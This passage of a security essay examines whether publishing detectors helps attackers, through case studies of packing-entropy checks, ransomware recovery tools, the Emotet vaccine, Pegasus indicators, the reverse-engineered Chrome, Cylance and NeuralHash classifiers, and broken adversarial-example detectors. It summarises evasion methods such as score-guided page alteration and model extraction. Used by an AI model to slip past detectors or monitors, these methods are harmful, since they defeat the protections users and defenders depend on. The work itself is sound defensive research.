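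Malware authors also didn't need to read the 2007 paper. Manalyze, a free analysis tool, flags sections with entropy above 7.0 bits as suspicious, and Detect It Easy long used the same threshold by default. A function in pefile, a widely used programming library, uses entropy alone to determine whether a file is packed. Courses and reference books also taught the link between packing and high entropy, according to Cisco's security research group, Talos. Anyone could download such a tool, run it on a new piece of malware and keep changing the file until the warning disappeared. This worked even with PEiD, a popular tool whose makers did not publish its code or entropy threshold, because users could still see its results.

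The 2007 paper may still have contributed indirectly, if toolmakers took the idea from it. Zeus would then fit Wagner and Soto's suspicion that attackers respond to a defense once enough machines use it. By that stage, keeping the method secret was no longer realistic, because analysts needed copies of the tools to use them.

Evading entropy checks had only minor drawbacks. Padding makes a file larger, and a simple substitution is much easier to undo than strong encryption once an analyst notices it. Malware authors who also wanted strong encryption could put it in an inner layer, where a scanner that reads the file without running it would not detect it.

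### Lower thresholds and new detectors

The obvious response was to lower the threshold, and the makers of Detect It Easy eventually reduced theirs from 7.0 to 6.5. To measure the downside, Li and colleagues tested both thresholds on 6,038 unpacked programs that come with Windows and about 14,500 packed files from the 2020 study.

| Part of the file measured | False positive rate at 7.0 | False positive rate at 6.5 | Packed files missed at 7.0 | Packed files missed at 6.5 |
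|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 2% | 20% | 99.97% | 71% |
| Each section | 18% | 39% | 99.97% | 44% |
| Short stretches | 25% | 47% | 31% | 10% |

The two figures of 99.97% only reflect how Mantovani and colleagues had chosen the files, so the column for 6.5 is more informative. When the tool measured whole files, a threshold of 6.5 missed most of the packed malware, even though it flagged a fifth of all Windows programs. When the tool measured short stretches, it caught 90% of the packed malware but also flagged almost half of the harmless programs.

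Other rules of thumb are also easy to evade. In *Evading Packing Detection*, D'Hondt, Bertrand Van Ouytsel and Legay (2024) evaded common open-source detectors by altering packed files in ways that required only slight changes to the packers. Researchers have therefore turned to neural networks that learn their own features. In *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations*, Alkhateeb, Ghorbani and Lashkari (2025) converted files into grayscale images, with one pixel per byte, and trained image classifiers on them. The classifiers also recognized files from packers that were not in their training data.

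Li and colleagues built Pack-ALM, a language model for machine code. It reads everything in a file as instructions, even the parts that aren't. Real code produces sensible sequences, while packed data produces nonsense that only looks like code, much as *boak* only looks like an English word. Unlike entropy, this approach takes the order of the bytes into account. The better of two versions flagged 0.3% of 9,828 ordinary programs and detected 95% of 13,553 low-entropy packed files, compared with 1% for Detect It Easy on the same packed files.

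Li and colleagues call Pack-ALM "adversarially robust", but they tested it on evasions that malware authors had developed against older detectors, and its training data included examples of low-entropy packing. They did not test an adaptive attack on the model itself. They released the code and the trained model, so an attacker would have white-box access. There are no reports yet of malware that evades Pack-ALM.

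The older tools still catch many packed files. In *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools*, Zhong, Qian and colleagues (2026) confirmed that files were packed by unpacking them, then tested common tools on those files. Several of the tools rely on entropy. On average, the tools recognized 64% of the files as packed. The sample included only files that some available unpacker could open, so it probably leaned toward well-known packers, whose users had made little effort to keep entropy low.

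## 2014 to 2021: how attackers responded to announced and secret defenses

The first paper on entropy checks appeared five years before the report on Zeus, too long a gap to show whether one led to the other. In some other cases, defenders kept a discovery secret until somebody announced it, and there are exact dates for what the attackers did next. Several involve recovery tools for ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Another involves a "vaccine", a harmless change to a computer that stops a particular piece of malware from running.

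Recovery tools and vaccines exploit a mistake in the attacker's software and are not detection statistics, so they are evidence only by analogy. Like detectors, they depend on something that the attacker could change but hasn't noticed. However, an attacker can correct a mistake with one update, which also improves the malware, while evading a detector can weaken an attack, as Jain and colleagues found with perplexity. Attackers may therefore have responded faster in these cases than they would to a published detector.

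### CryptoDefense

In 2014 Fabian Wosar, a researcher at the antivirus company Emsisoft, found a mistake in a new ransomware strain called CryptoDefense. Its developer had used the encryption functions built into Windows, which save a copy of the key by default, and had not turned that off. The key that victims were supposed to buy was therefore still on their computers, and Wosar wrote a tool to retrieve it.

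ProPublica's *The Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Hackers Had a Secret Weapon* describes how Wosar tried to help victims without alerting the ransomware's developer. He looked for them through support forums and volunteer networks, gave the tool only to people who came forward, and avoided explaining how it worked. The tool recovered files on at least 350 computers. The developer eventually noticed but, according to Wosar's colleague Sarah White, had no idea how the victims were unlocking their files.

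Then another antivirus company, Symantec, discovered the same mistake. Its blog post explained that the key remained on the infected computer, as SecurityWeek reported at the time. Within 24 hours the criminals were spreading a corrected version. They renamed it CryptoWall and went on to make $325 million.

This is good evidence that the explanation mattered, because the developer already knew that somebody had beaten the ransomware and still hadn't fixed it. But the account comes from White and Wosar, whose side had a grievance against Symantec, and Symantec's later owner declined to comment. White also said in PortSwigger's *I'm (not) with stupid* that the post appeared only a few days after the recovery tool, so nobody knows how long the secret would have lasted. She believed the developer would never have found the mistake alone. Wosar's earlier experience suggests otherwise, because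 the developer of a strain he had broken in 2012 eventually noticed and released a revised version, so it would be wrong to attribute all of the $325 million to the blog post.

The quiet approach also had limited reach. Symantec reported that its software had blocked over 11,000 CryptoDefense infections in more than 100 countries. These blocked attempts left no victims, but they suggest that the criminals were attacking far more people than Wosar could find through forums.

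### DarkSide and Bitdefender

The same thing happened in January 2021 to a more capable gang. DarkSide attacked companies and typically demanded $5 million or more. In November 2020 it began supplying its ransomware to partners for a share of the ransom, and during the changeover it started giving several victims the same key. A month later Michael Gillespie, another researcher, was helping a victim who had paid. He and Wosar extracted the key from the tool DarkSide had supplied and found it also unlocked other victims' files. White quietly asked firms that handle such attacks to send DarkSide victims to the researchers. The gang mostly took Christmas off, and they expected to help dozens of companies in the new year.

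On January 11, the antivirus company Bitdefender announced a free tool that exploited the same mistake. The next day DarkSide said it had fixed the problem, which had affected up to 40% of its keys, and thanked Bitdefender. In May DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut its pipeline down and paid a $4.4 million ransom.

ProPublica suggests that without the announcement, Colonial might have recovered its files with Wosar and Gillespie's tool. This would have been possible only if the mistake had gone unfixed for another four months and had affected Colonial's key. Wosar and Gillespie conceded that the gang might soon have noticed anyway, for example by reading emails in the networks it broke into. Shared keys are also hard to hide, because every victim who pays receives a key that works for other victims.

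Wosar thought that Bitdefender's release of a tool was enough by itself to reveal the mistake. He said that in the early days of ransomware, criminals often couldn't tell how somebody had broken their code unless a researcher pointed it out, but by 2021 the gangs had skilled people who could take apart a recovery tool and fix the flaw within 24 hours. If he is right, a defender who releases a working tool to the public has in effect published the method, as with the packing detectors that malware authors could download.

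Bitdefender stood by its decision. Bogdan Botezatu, its director of threat research, told ProPublica that most victims have no connection to ransomware support groups and find out about a tool only through the news or a web search. He also doubted that a tool can stay secret, because attackers can pose as home users or companies that need help. Bitdefender had not known about the earlier discovery. It had expected that DarkSide might adapt, and thought the gang might have spotted the mistake anyway. The company had directly helped more than a dozen DarkSide victims and believed many others had used the tool on their own.

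In a longer reply, Bitdefender (2021) added that most ransomware attacks never become public, so nobody can count the victims, let alone contact them. It compared a recovery tool to a vaccine against a virus that is likely to mutate. The vaccine still helps people exposed to the current variant, it argued, and withholding it in the hope of finding each of them would be bad health policy. It also argued that an announcement temporarily disrupts the attackers, and that defenders depend on sharing knowledge, as they do when they publish vulnerabilities in ordinary software.

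The two sides were mostly concerned with different victims. A public tool helps companies whose files are already locked, and it keeps working on those files after the gang has corrected its software. Secrecy helps companies that the gang has yet to attack. In January 2021 the mistake was about two months old, and the gang had just had its quietest weeks, as DarkSide pointed out when it mocked Bitdefender's timing. Waiting to publish would probably have helped more companies, provided that they reached the researchers. Emsisoft apparently helped victims in secret later in 2021, when it dealt with another gang, BlackMatter. According to the blog of a company called Liberty Center One, which cites the news site ZDNet, Emsisoft quietly gave victims their keys for several months and cost the gang millions of dollars.

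Bitdefender's best argument applies only weakly to a detector that screens incoming messages, because such a detector has no locked files to rescue. How the secrets ended is more relevant. With both CryptoDefense and DarkSide, a second company independently found the same mistake and announced it. A team can keep a discovery secret only as long as other defenders fail to make it or agree to stay silent too.

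### EmoCrash

In 2020 a large group of defenders agreed to keep a defense against the Emotet malware secret. Emotet spread by email, stole messages from its victims and installed other criminals' malware. In early February its developers overhauled the code. In *EmoCrash*, Quinn (2020) recounts finding a bug in the new version within about two days and writing a small script that made Emotet crash before it could install itself. Quinn's employer, the security company Binary Defense, distributed the script to defenders around the world from February 12, on condition that nobody post it publicly. The script worked for 182 days by Binary Defense's count, until an Emotet update removed the faulty code on August 6.

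Emotet sent no spam for about 161 of the 182 days, or 88%, so the vaccine had little to protect against for most of that time. The spam stopped around February 7, before Binary Defense had shared the script, and resumed on July 17. The vaccine lasted another 20 days after that. It probably didn't cause the pause, since Emotet had also paused for four months the year before, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Vaccine’ Kept Emotet Infections Away for Six Months*.

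The developers kept working during the pause, which makes this somewhat stronger evidence for secrecy than the 20 days alone. An update in April changed how Emotet installed itself, but the malware still checked for older copies, and this check triggered the crash before the malware could contact its operators. Some organizations found existing infections this way. If the developers had known about the bug, they would presumably have removed it in April, or at least before they resumed sending spam in July. The bug seems to have stayed secret from them for nearly six months, even though defenders in many countries knew about it.

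Quinn offers no evidence that the developers had discovered the vaccine by August, and they may have just been deleting old code. Quinn suggests that another change in the April update may have been a response to countermeasures that were more public. If so, the developers responded to publicized defenses but missed the secret vaccine, though this is a guess about their motives.

### Blinking in fake videos

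Li, Chang and Lyu's *In Ictu Oculi* (June 2018) described a way to detect deepfakes, videos in which a neural network replaces one person's face with another's, by measuring how often the person blinks. Healthy adults blink every 2 to 10 seconds. The first widely available deepfake program produced faces that rarely blinked, because its network learned from photos and few published photos show people with their eyes closed.

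The detector finds the face in each frame, cuts out the eyes and uses a neural network to classify them as open or closed. The network also uses earlier frames, because a blink is a movement and a single frame can be ambiguous. It scored 0.99, where 1 is perfect, at telling open eyes from closed ones in ten test videos. This score doesn't measure how well the detector tells fake videos from real ones. *Detecting ‘Deepfake’ Videos in the Blink of an Eye*, Lyu's article for the general public, reports a detection rate of over 95% but gives no false positive rate.

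The researchers told readers how the detector would fail. In their paper, they called blinking "a relatively easy cue" and noted that forgers could add it with more training data, better models or later editing. Lyu was more specific in his article, explaining that training on pictures of closed eyes, or on video, would produce fakes that blink. He called the detector a start rather than a permanent solution.

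Fakes did begin to blink. The University at Buffalo's *How to stop AI deepfakes from sinking society — and science* (2023) states that generators have since fixed the problem but doesn't say when, so the change could have come at any time over five years. Even an exact date would not show that the detector was the reason. People who make fake videos had another reason to fix the flaw, because a face that never blinks also looks wrong to human viewers. Training a generator on video instead of photos would have fixed it, even if the developer had never heard of the detector. Publication may have drawn attention to the flaw sooner, but better training data would very likely have removed it anyway.

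Padding a file to evade entropy checks had no other benefit for malware authors, but adding blinking also made forgers' videos more realistic. A detector that looks for a defect in the attacker's product will probably stop working as the product improves, whether or not anyone publishes the method, so there is less benefit to keeping it secret.

### Pegasus

Pegasus is spyware that NSO Group sells to governments. It can take over a phone without the owner clicking on anything. Investigators look for it by comparing a phone's records with a list of indicators of compromise, which are traces left by earlier infections. This method is a simple detector whose statistic is the number of matches.

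In July 2021, Amnesty International published its Pegasus detection methods in the *Forensic Methodology Report*. It released 700 internet domains that Pegasus used, the names of the processes (running programs) that Pegasus left in a phone's records, and email addresses linked to the accounts that sent the attacks. Amnesty also released the Mobile Verification Toolkit (MVT), a free program that checks a phone against such lists.

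Investigators had been publishing parts of this information since 2016, and Amnesty had tracked what NSO did each time. The evidence for the period after July 2021 comes from two other groups. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published *Triple Threat* (2023). Frielingsdorf, head of research at iVerify, a company that sells phone security software, wrote about the changes in *Key IOCs for Pegasus and Predator Spyware Cleaned With iOS 26 Update* (2025).

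| What became public | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|
| August 2018: Amnesty and Citizen Lab report on Pegasus attacks and servers | NSO shut down many of the servers shortly afterwards and introduced a new network from September |
| Late October 2019: WhatsApp notifies users whom Pegasus may have targeted | NSO registered many new domains in November |
| December 2020: Citizen Lab names several domains in the new network | Part of that network began to go offline in early 2021 |
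| July 2021: Amnesty releases its indicators and MVT | Versions of Pegasus from 2022 erased more of the phone's logs and used the names of genuine system processes |

NSO's response in August 2018 is the clearest. Once a domain is on a public list, anyone can search for it or block it, so NSO had good reason to abandon its listed domains. But replacing the servers did not hide Pegasus for long. In 2019, Amnesty found one of the new domains on a Moroccan activist's phone, identified what was distinctive about its setup, and used this to find 200 more, then another 500.

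The changes after July 2021 are harder to attribute to Amnesty's release, because Pegasus was already deleting traces by then. It removed the names of its processes from one table in a phone's database but left the matching entries in another. Amnesty found this mismatch on infected phones and on none of the clean ones. NSO had advertised that Pegasus left no traces, so it had a commercial reason to delete them regardless of what anyone published. NSO also knew what traces its own software left, so it could learn from the release only which ones investigators had noticed.

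Even so, the change in process names looks like a response. Many of the names on Amnesty's list were slight misspellings of Apple's own, such as "launchafd" for "launchd", which are easy to catch with a list. The later versions that Frielingsdorf describes used Apple's real names, so a simple list that flagged them would also flag healthy phones.

By 2022 Pegasus was wiping the log that an iPhone keeps when it shuts down, and investigators began to treat a wiped log as suspicious. In 2025 Apple released an update that overwrote this log at every restart, which destroyed the old evidence without any effort by NSO. Frielingsdorf (2026) reports in *With iOS 26.2 Release Apple Reverses Course on Shutdown* that newer versions of Pegasus no longer leave those traces.

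Citizen Lab responded by withholding its indicators. In 2022 its investigators found matches on phones in Mexico with four indicators they had first seen between August and December 2021. The matches helped them discover three new methods that NSO had used to infect iPhones in 2022. Citizen Lab published these findings without the indicators because it believed NSO was making concerted efforts to evade detection. It gave technical details privately to Apple, which then tightened the iPhone's security. The four indicators had kept working for months while they were secret, but it is unclear how much of this was due to secrecy, because Citizen Lab gave no comparable figure for the indicators Amnesty had published.

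Outside review did not depend on publication either, since Citizen Lab checked Amnesty's methods from a draft before the release. Its *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International’s Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware* found that 28 of the 45 process names in the draft were also on a list Citizen Lab had compiled independently. Publication did let other groups check phones without asking either organization, and find past infections. In that respect the indicators resemble Bitdefender's recovery tool.

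Investigators have since settled on publishing some indicators and keeping others secret. MVT's documentation warns that public indicators can't show that a phone is clean, because they may miss recent traces, and that a reliable check requires non-public ones. Apple went further in 2024, dropping a lawsuit against NSO because continuing posed "too significant a risk" of exposing Apple's own methods, as SecurityWeek's *Apple Suddenly Drops NSO Group Spyware Lawsuit* reported.

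Some signs of Pegasus have lasted despite publication. An NSO team sets up separate accounts and domains for each customer, so that discovering one customer's attacks doesn't expose the others. Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* explains that this separation also helps investigators, because if the same account turns up on several phones, the same customer attacked them all. Amnesty has found no exception in hundreds of cases, although its 2021 report had already listed which accounts appeared on which victims' phones. NSO can replace a domain cheaply, but giving up the separation would remove a protection that its customers pay for.

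## 2016 to 2021: detectors that were kept secret and then exposed

Citizen Lab could decide who saw its Pegasus indicators. A company whose detector protects millions of people has less control, because it has to install the detector on their devices or run it on whatever strangers send them. Between 2016 and 2021, outsiders worked out important unpublished parts of four commercial detectors: Google's phishing filter in the Chrome browser, the antivirus program CylancePROTECT, Proofpoint's email filter and Apple's image matcher NeuralHash.

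### Detectors installed on users' devices

Phishing pages imitate trusted websites to steal passwords and payment details. Chrome looked up each address on blacklists and scored every unlisted page with 2,130 weighted rules. Nearly all the rules depended on one to four features, such as a word on the page or the domain of a link. If the score reached 0.5, Chrome sent the address to Google's servers, which decided whether to block the page, so a phishing page that stayed below 0.5 avoided this second check.

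Google had published very little about the filter. It couldn't hide the program code, because Chrome's development version is open source, but it hid most of the features by storing them as hashes. A hash is a fixed-length code computed from a piece of text. It can't practically be reversed, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether the result is on the list. *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) describes extracting the hashes with a debugging tool and then trying words, web addresses and short combinations of letters. This fully recovered 1,807 of the rules, or 85%. Lei, Chen and colleagues took their guesses from real websites in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (2020), and recovered more of the features in 12 hours, about half the computing time the first team had used. Guessing worked because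 most of Google's features were words and addresses that occur on ordinary web pages, not long random strings, which hashing protects well.

Liang and colleagues then altered 100 real phishing pages, and all of them got past the filter. The score of an imitation Chase Bank login page fell from 0.9986 to 0.2784. Google's developers had argued that attacks on a similar classifier on their own servers would be limited or expensive, since a disguised phishing page would no longer work or look like the original. But Liang and colleagues could get pages past the browser filter with changes that victims wouldn't see.

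Their paper mentions no reply from Google. The company later added a second classifier that judges a screenshot of the page. In 2023 Miao, Feng and colleagues reported in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* that the 2016 method still worked on the older classifier. They also extracted the new one and altered 135 phishing pages, all of which got past it. Altering a page took an average of 10.7 minutes on an ordinary processor. The team showed altered and original pages to 23 computer science students, who spotted the changes on 34% of the altered pages but also reported changes on 33% of the originals.

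Cylance, an antivirus company owned by BlackBerry, protected its detector more thoroughly. It scrambled the program's code to make it hard to read and encrypted the neural network that scored files. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (July 2019) describes how the security company Skylight Cyber got around both protections. The program could write each file's score to a log, from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most harmless. Skylight also found that it could run Cylance's own scoring code on any file while the network was still encrypted.

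The program also had a list of exceptions for certain harmless software, including a popular online game. Skylight suspected that the network itself had learned to favor such software, so its researchers added material from the game to malicious files. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the average score of 384 malicious files rose from about −920 to 630. Skylight reported that up to 89% of them passed as harmless. In Cylance's own tests, the method succeeded 50% of the time, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). This public warning described the effort required as low at either rate. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reported that the whole project, including the write-up, took about a week.

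Skylight went to a journalist before telling Cylance. Within three days BlackBerry Cylance (2019) announced that it had fixed the scoring on its servers and would update customers' computers over the next few days. It denied that the trick was a universal bypass, saying that the trick defeated one component in certain circumstances. The company removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering, but the CERT Coordination Center thought the remaining features could almost certainly be exploited by similar tricks. Skylight had withheld the name of the game to give Cylance time to respond. In September it published the name and the material itself, although it said in the same update that the home edition was still vulnerable.

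In early August 2021 Apple announced a system for finding child sexual abuse material among photos stored in iCloud. The system relied on NeuralHash, which reduces a picture to a short code. Unlike the hashes in Chrome, this code is meant to stay the same after small changes, such as resizing, so that altered copies of a known illegal picture still match. A version of NeuralHash was already hidden in the iPhone's operating system. On August 18, less than three weeks after the announcement, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a reconstruction of it, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Hours later somebody else produced a collision, two different pictures with the same code, according to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021).

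A collision could make a harmless picture look like a prohibited one, which is the opposite of an evasion. But anyone with the reconstruction could also test in private which changes to a picture altered its code, and early results of such tests appeared the same day. Apple replied that this was not the final version of NeuralHash, but that was a weak defense of secrecy because the final version would also have had to run on people's phones. *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork, described the collision as unsurprising and said it changed little. The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021), writing that Apple seemed never to have considered how attackers would treat the system as a whole.

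Liang and colleagues pointed out that code obfuscation makes such work harder but can't prevent it, because an attacker who controls the device can always watch the detector run. The attacker can also test any number of inputs unnoticed, as with the packing detectors that malware authors could download.

### Scores that reach the sender

An attacker can't take apart a filter that runs on someone else's mail server, but can still learn from its responses. Proofpoint's filter wrote spam scores into email headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. If a message went to an address that didn't exist, a Proofpoint customer's mail server could send an error notice containing the scores back to the sender.

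Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, collected emails that Proofpoint had scored and used them to train a copy of its scoring model. They presented the work at a security conference and published their code. MITRE's public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as *CVE-2019-20634*. According to the entry, attackers could use such a copy to write emails that get better scores.

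Proofpoint rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. Its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explained that the copied score was an intermediate result from one spam engine, which the product didn't use directly to block mail or detect malware. Proofpoint said it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers also had a newer engine, which adapted to each recipient in real time. It recommended that customers reject mail to nonexistent addresses before an error notice could go out. They could also remove the scores from the headers, which Proofpoint said would not make the product less effective. If so, the leak was easy to avoid, unlike the exposure of a detector that has to run on the attacker's own device.

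Lei and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from knowing a detector's rules when the attacker can already see its scores. They attacked Chrome's older filter with three levels of knowledge of its rules, using 305 real phishing pages that it had flagged. A program altered each page step by step until the score fell below 0.5, without changing how the page looked or worked. The number of changes also indicates how often the attacker had to query the filter.

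| What the attacker knew | Pages that evaded the filter | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, weights and score | 305 of 305 | 1.3 |
| Rules and score | 305 of 305 | 6.0 |
| Score only | 305 of 305 | 5.0 for 298 pages, over 540 for the other seven |

All three attacks took less than a second per page on average. For most pages, an attacker who saw only the score needed about as many changes as one who also knew the rules. The exceptions were seven difficult pages, where the attacker without the rules had to add material from legitimate sites more or less at random. The hardest page took 1,032 additions, which is few for a program that can query the filter freely, but a remote service could notice hundreds of near-identical submissions.

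These results make secrecy look weaker than it usually is, because Lei and colleagues could see a score that Chrome does not normally display. They had to modify the browser's source code to print it. An attacker who sees only whether a page passes learns nothing from a change that lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7. The team considered at least eight other phishing detectors but could not attack them this way, because each was either unavailable to the public or gave no score.

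The same paper proposes a defense against this kind of search, called Pelican, which compares each new page with phishing pages the system recently caught. Pelican recognized all 915 altered pages, three for each original. However, the team had designed those pages to evade Chrome's filter, not Pelican. Pelican also works only if the defender has already caught the original page, and an attacker can prevent that by preparing the page on a private copy of the detector.

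### Attacks that carry over

Attacks often transfer from one model to another, as they did from the stand-ins to PDFrate. Two detectors for the same task have to separate the same kinds of input, so they may well rely on similar signals. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on an open detector and use it against a secret one.

Lei and colleagues tried this on TrafficLight, a phishing detector from Bitdefender. There was no public information about its design, and part of it ran on the company's servers. TrafficLight had flagged 32 of the 305 original pages. The team had made versions of these 32 pages to evade Chrome's filter, and it checked how many of those versions also got past TrafficLight.

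| What the attacker knew about Chrome's filter | Pages that also passed TrafficLight |
|---|---|
| Rules, weights and score | 0 of 32 |
| Rules and score | 16 of 32 |
| Score only | 26 of 32 |

The attack program did worst against TrafficLight when it had full information about Chrome's filter, because it then made one or two changes that affected only that filter. With less information, it made broader changes that also removed whatever TrafficLight was detecting. The sample is small and covers only one pair of detectors, but the result suggests that publishing a detector's exact weights mostly endangers that detector, and that attacks that don't need those details are a bigger threat to other detectors. Keeping TrafficLight's design secret gave it little protection against those attacks.

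### How much secrecy was worth

Skilled people exposed these detectors in days or weeks. But the published accounts of the four cases describe researchers and hobbyists, and don't mention criminals using what they found. Criminals may not have needed these findings. When Lei and colleagues ran 3,000 phishing sites through Chrome's older filter, it flagged only 305. Chrome's blacklists may have caught many of the others, but about nine in ten of the sites could pass this filter without any attempt to evade it. The lack of criminal attacks on the filter is therefore poor evidence that hashing its features deterred anyone.

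Attacks with tighter limits were less successful. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) tested easy changes that they considered realistic for a phisher. These reduced phishing detectors' performance by only 3 to 10%, and some detectors were immune to the most realistic ones. The researchers still called such attacks a subtle threat because they take so little effort.

A 2021 competition also gives an idea of how much effort evasion can take. Contestants had to alter 10 phishing pages so that seven models each gave them a phishing probability below 0.1, without changing how the pages looked. Among tied teams, the one that had sent the fewest queries ranked highest. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, internal tests showed that a perfect score was possible but took a few days of intense effort. Lei and colleagues' program needed less than a second per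 page, not counting the time spent building it, but it had to get past only one model, with a threshold of 0.5.

Evading one detector may also not be enough, because companies often use several. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes phishing sites that evaded a model designed to recognize imitations of well-known brands, but other parts of the same system caught them. Cylance's customers had less protection of this kind. The company's chief scientist told Vice that it also used signatures and hand-written rules, but that the neural network took precedence over them.

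How long a stolen secret stays useful depends on how often the defender changes the part that the attacker relies on. Cylance retrained its model only about every six months, so a weakness could last a long time. Proofpoint relied on frequent updates to make any copy of its model outdated, but nobody has published a test of whether that worked. Google retrained Chrome's older filter every day, but this changed the weights and not necessarily the rules, and attackers who knew only the rules could still get every page through.

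These four cases can't show how often secrecy works, because it failed in all of them. Researchers who study a closed detector and learn nothing have little to publish, and a company whose detector has stayed secret has no reason to say so.

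## 2017 to 2023: detectors for manipulated images and poisoned training data

Academic detectors are easier to study in bulk than commercial ones because their designers publish how they work. From 2017 on, researchers collected batches of published defenses for image classifiers and attacked every defense in them. The results give something like a failure rate, which a handful of exposed commercial detectors could not provide. But they are weaker evidence of what criminals would do, because researchers carried out all the attacks.

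### Ten detectors for adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input, typically a photo, that an attacker has altered so slightly that it looks unchanged to a person but a classifier mislabels it. Researchers first tried to build classifiers that would label such images correctly. They had little success, so some tried to detect and reject the images instead, hoping that the alterations left a trace that natural images don't have.

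Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors. Wagner had also co-written the 2002 study of mimicry attacks. Carlini and Wagner took the detectors from the first seven papers to propose them, all from the previous year, instead of picking ones that looked weak. Most of their tests used two standard collections of small images, MNIST (grayscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (color photos in ten categories, such as trucks and airplanes).

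They considered three attackers. The first doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier. The second knows everything, including the detector's parameters. The third knows the detection method and how the designers trained the detector, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.

The difficulty of evasion was measured by how much the attack distorted the image, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixels. Fooling an unprotected MNIST classifier took an average distortion of 2.05. Spread evenly, that would change every pixel by about 7% of the range from black to white.

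Several of the detectors use principal component analysis, which describes an image as a combination of patterns, ordered from those that vary most between images ("major patterns" in the table) to those that vary least ("minor patterns").

| What the detector used | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" label in the classifier | Caught 98.5% (MNIST) | Always succeeded, distortion 2.26 |
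| A second network that examines the image | Caught 98% (MNIST) | Always succeeded, distortion 2.31 |
| A second network that examines the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81%, with 28% false positives (CIFAR-10) | Succeeded, distortion 0.23 instead of 0.17 |
| The strength of minor patterns in the image | Worked on MNIST, no signal on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded |
| A classifier that sees only the major patterns | Not reported | Easier to fool than a good classifier with no defense |
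| Patterns in the classifier's inner layers | Caught 62%, with 37% false positives (MNIST) | Not needed |
| A statistical test on whole sets of images | Found no difference on either collection | Not needed |
| How close the embedding is to those of training images | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded on MNIST, distortion 3.81 |
| How much predictions vary when parts of the network are switched off at random | Caught 75% (MNIST) and 95% (CIFAR-10) | Succeeded 98% of the time, distortion 3.68 (MNIST) |
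| The prediction after blurring the image | Undid 80% of the weaker attacks | Succeeded with no extra distortion |

Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their designers had reported, even against the attacker who was unaware of them. The designers had mostly tested against older, weaker attacks. The detector that examined inner layers, for instance, caught 99% of those, but against a stronger general-purpose attack it caught 81% and flagged more than a quarter of the natural images. An attacker could get past a detector like this by using a better attack on the classifier, without reading the paper that described the detector.

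Other detectors were much easier to evade for an attacker who knew how they worked. One of them runs the same image through the network many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, a technique known as dropout. Natural images tend to get the same answer each time, while the answers for adversarial examples vary. On CIFAR-10, this detector caught 95% of attacks by someone unaware of it, but an informed attacker succeeded 98% of the time. Evasion still took some skill. Carlini and Wagner's first attack with full knowledge failed because the detector caught 60% of the images, and they had to work out why before they could design a better attack.

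Evading dropout also required the most distortion. It roughly quintupled the distortion on CIFAR-10, to 1.1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so this is like changing each by about 2% of its range, which people can't see. On MNIST the distortion began to be noticeable, as it did for the detector that compares embeddings. The embedding detector was useless on CIFAR-10, where it scored 80% of the adversarial examples as more normal than the original photos. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

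The attacker without the trained detector did almost as well as the one with full knowledge. Against the defense that adds an "adversarial" label, this attacker trained a substitute on separate data and succeeded 98% of the time, with 4% more distortion than the same procedure needed against an unprotected classifier. Against the dropout defense, the success rate was 90%, rising to 98% with 15% more distortion. Against the detector that compares embeddings, an attacker with 5% of the training data did as well as one with full knowledge. These results resemble those for PDFrate, where most of the attacker's benefit came from knowing the features. Withholding code didn't prevent the attacks either, because Carlini and Wagner rebuilt detectors from the papers when the designers of seven of the ten had not released their code, even when asked.

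### Defenses that passed their designers' own tests

An obvious response was for designers to attack their own defenses before publishing them. Most began to do so over the next three years, but it helped less than one might expect.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from papers just accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed that their defenses withstood an attacker with full knowledge, and none offered a mathematical proof. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that pushes the classifier toward an error. Seven of the defenses made the gradient useless, for example by adding a rounding step or randomness. The usual attacks then failed, so the defenses looked strong, but altered images that fooled the classifier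 still existed and other methods could find them. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partly.

One defense randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had said it was computationally "impossible" to carry out a stronger attack that accounted for many more of the random settings. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, which reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

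Another of the seven was a detector that used a statistic based on an image's distances to its neighbors. Its designers had tried to evade it with an adaptive attack and failed. Athalye and colleagues evaded it without an adaptive attack, using adversarial examples that fooled the classifier with high confidence. The detector missed these examples even when the attacker didn't know it existed.

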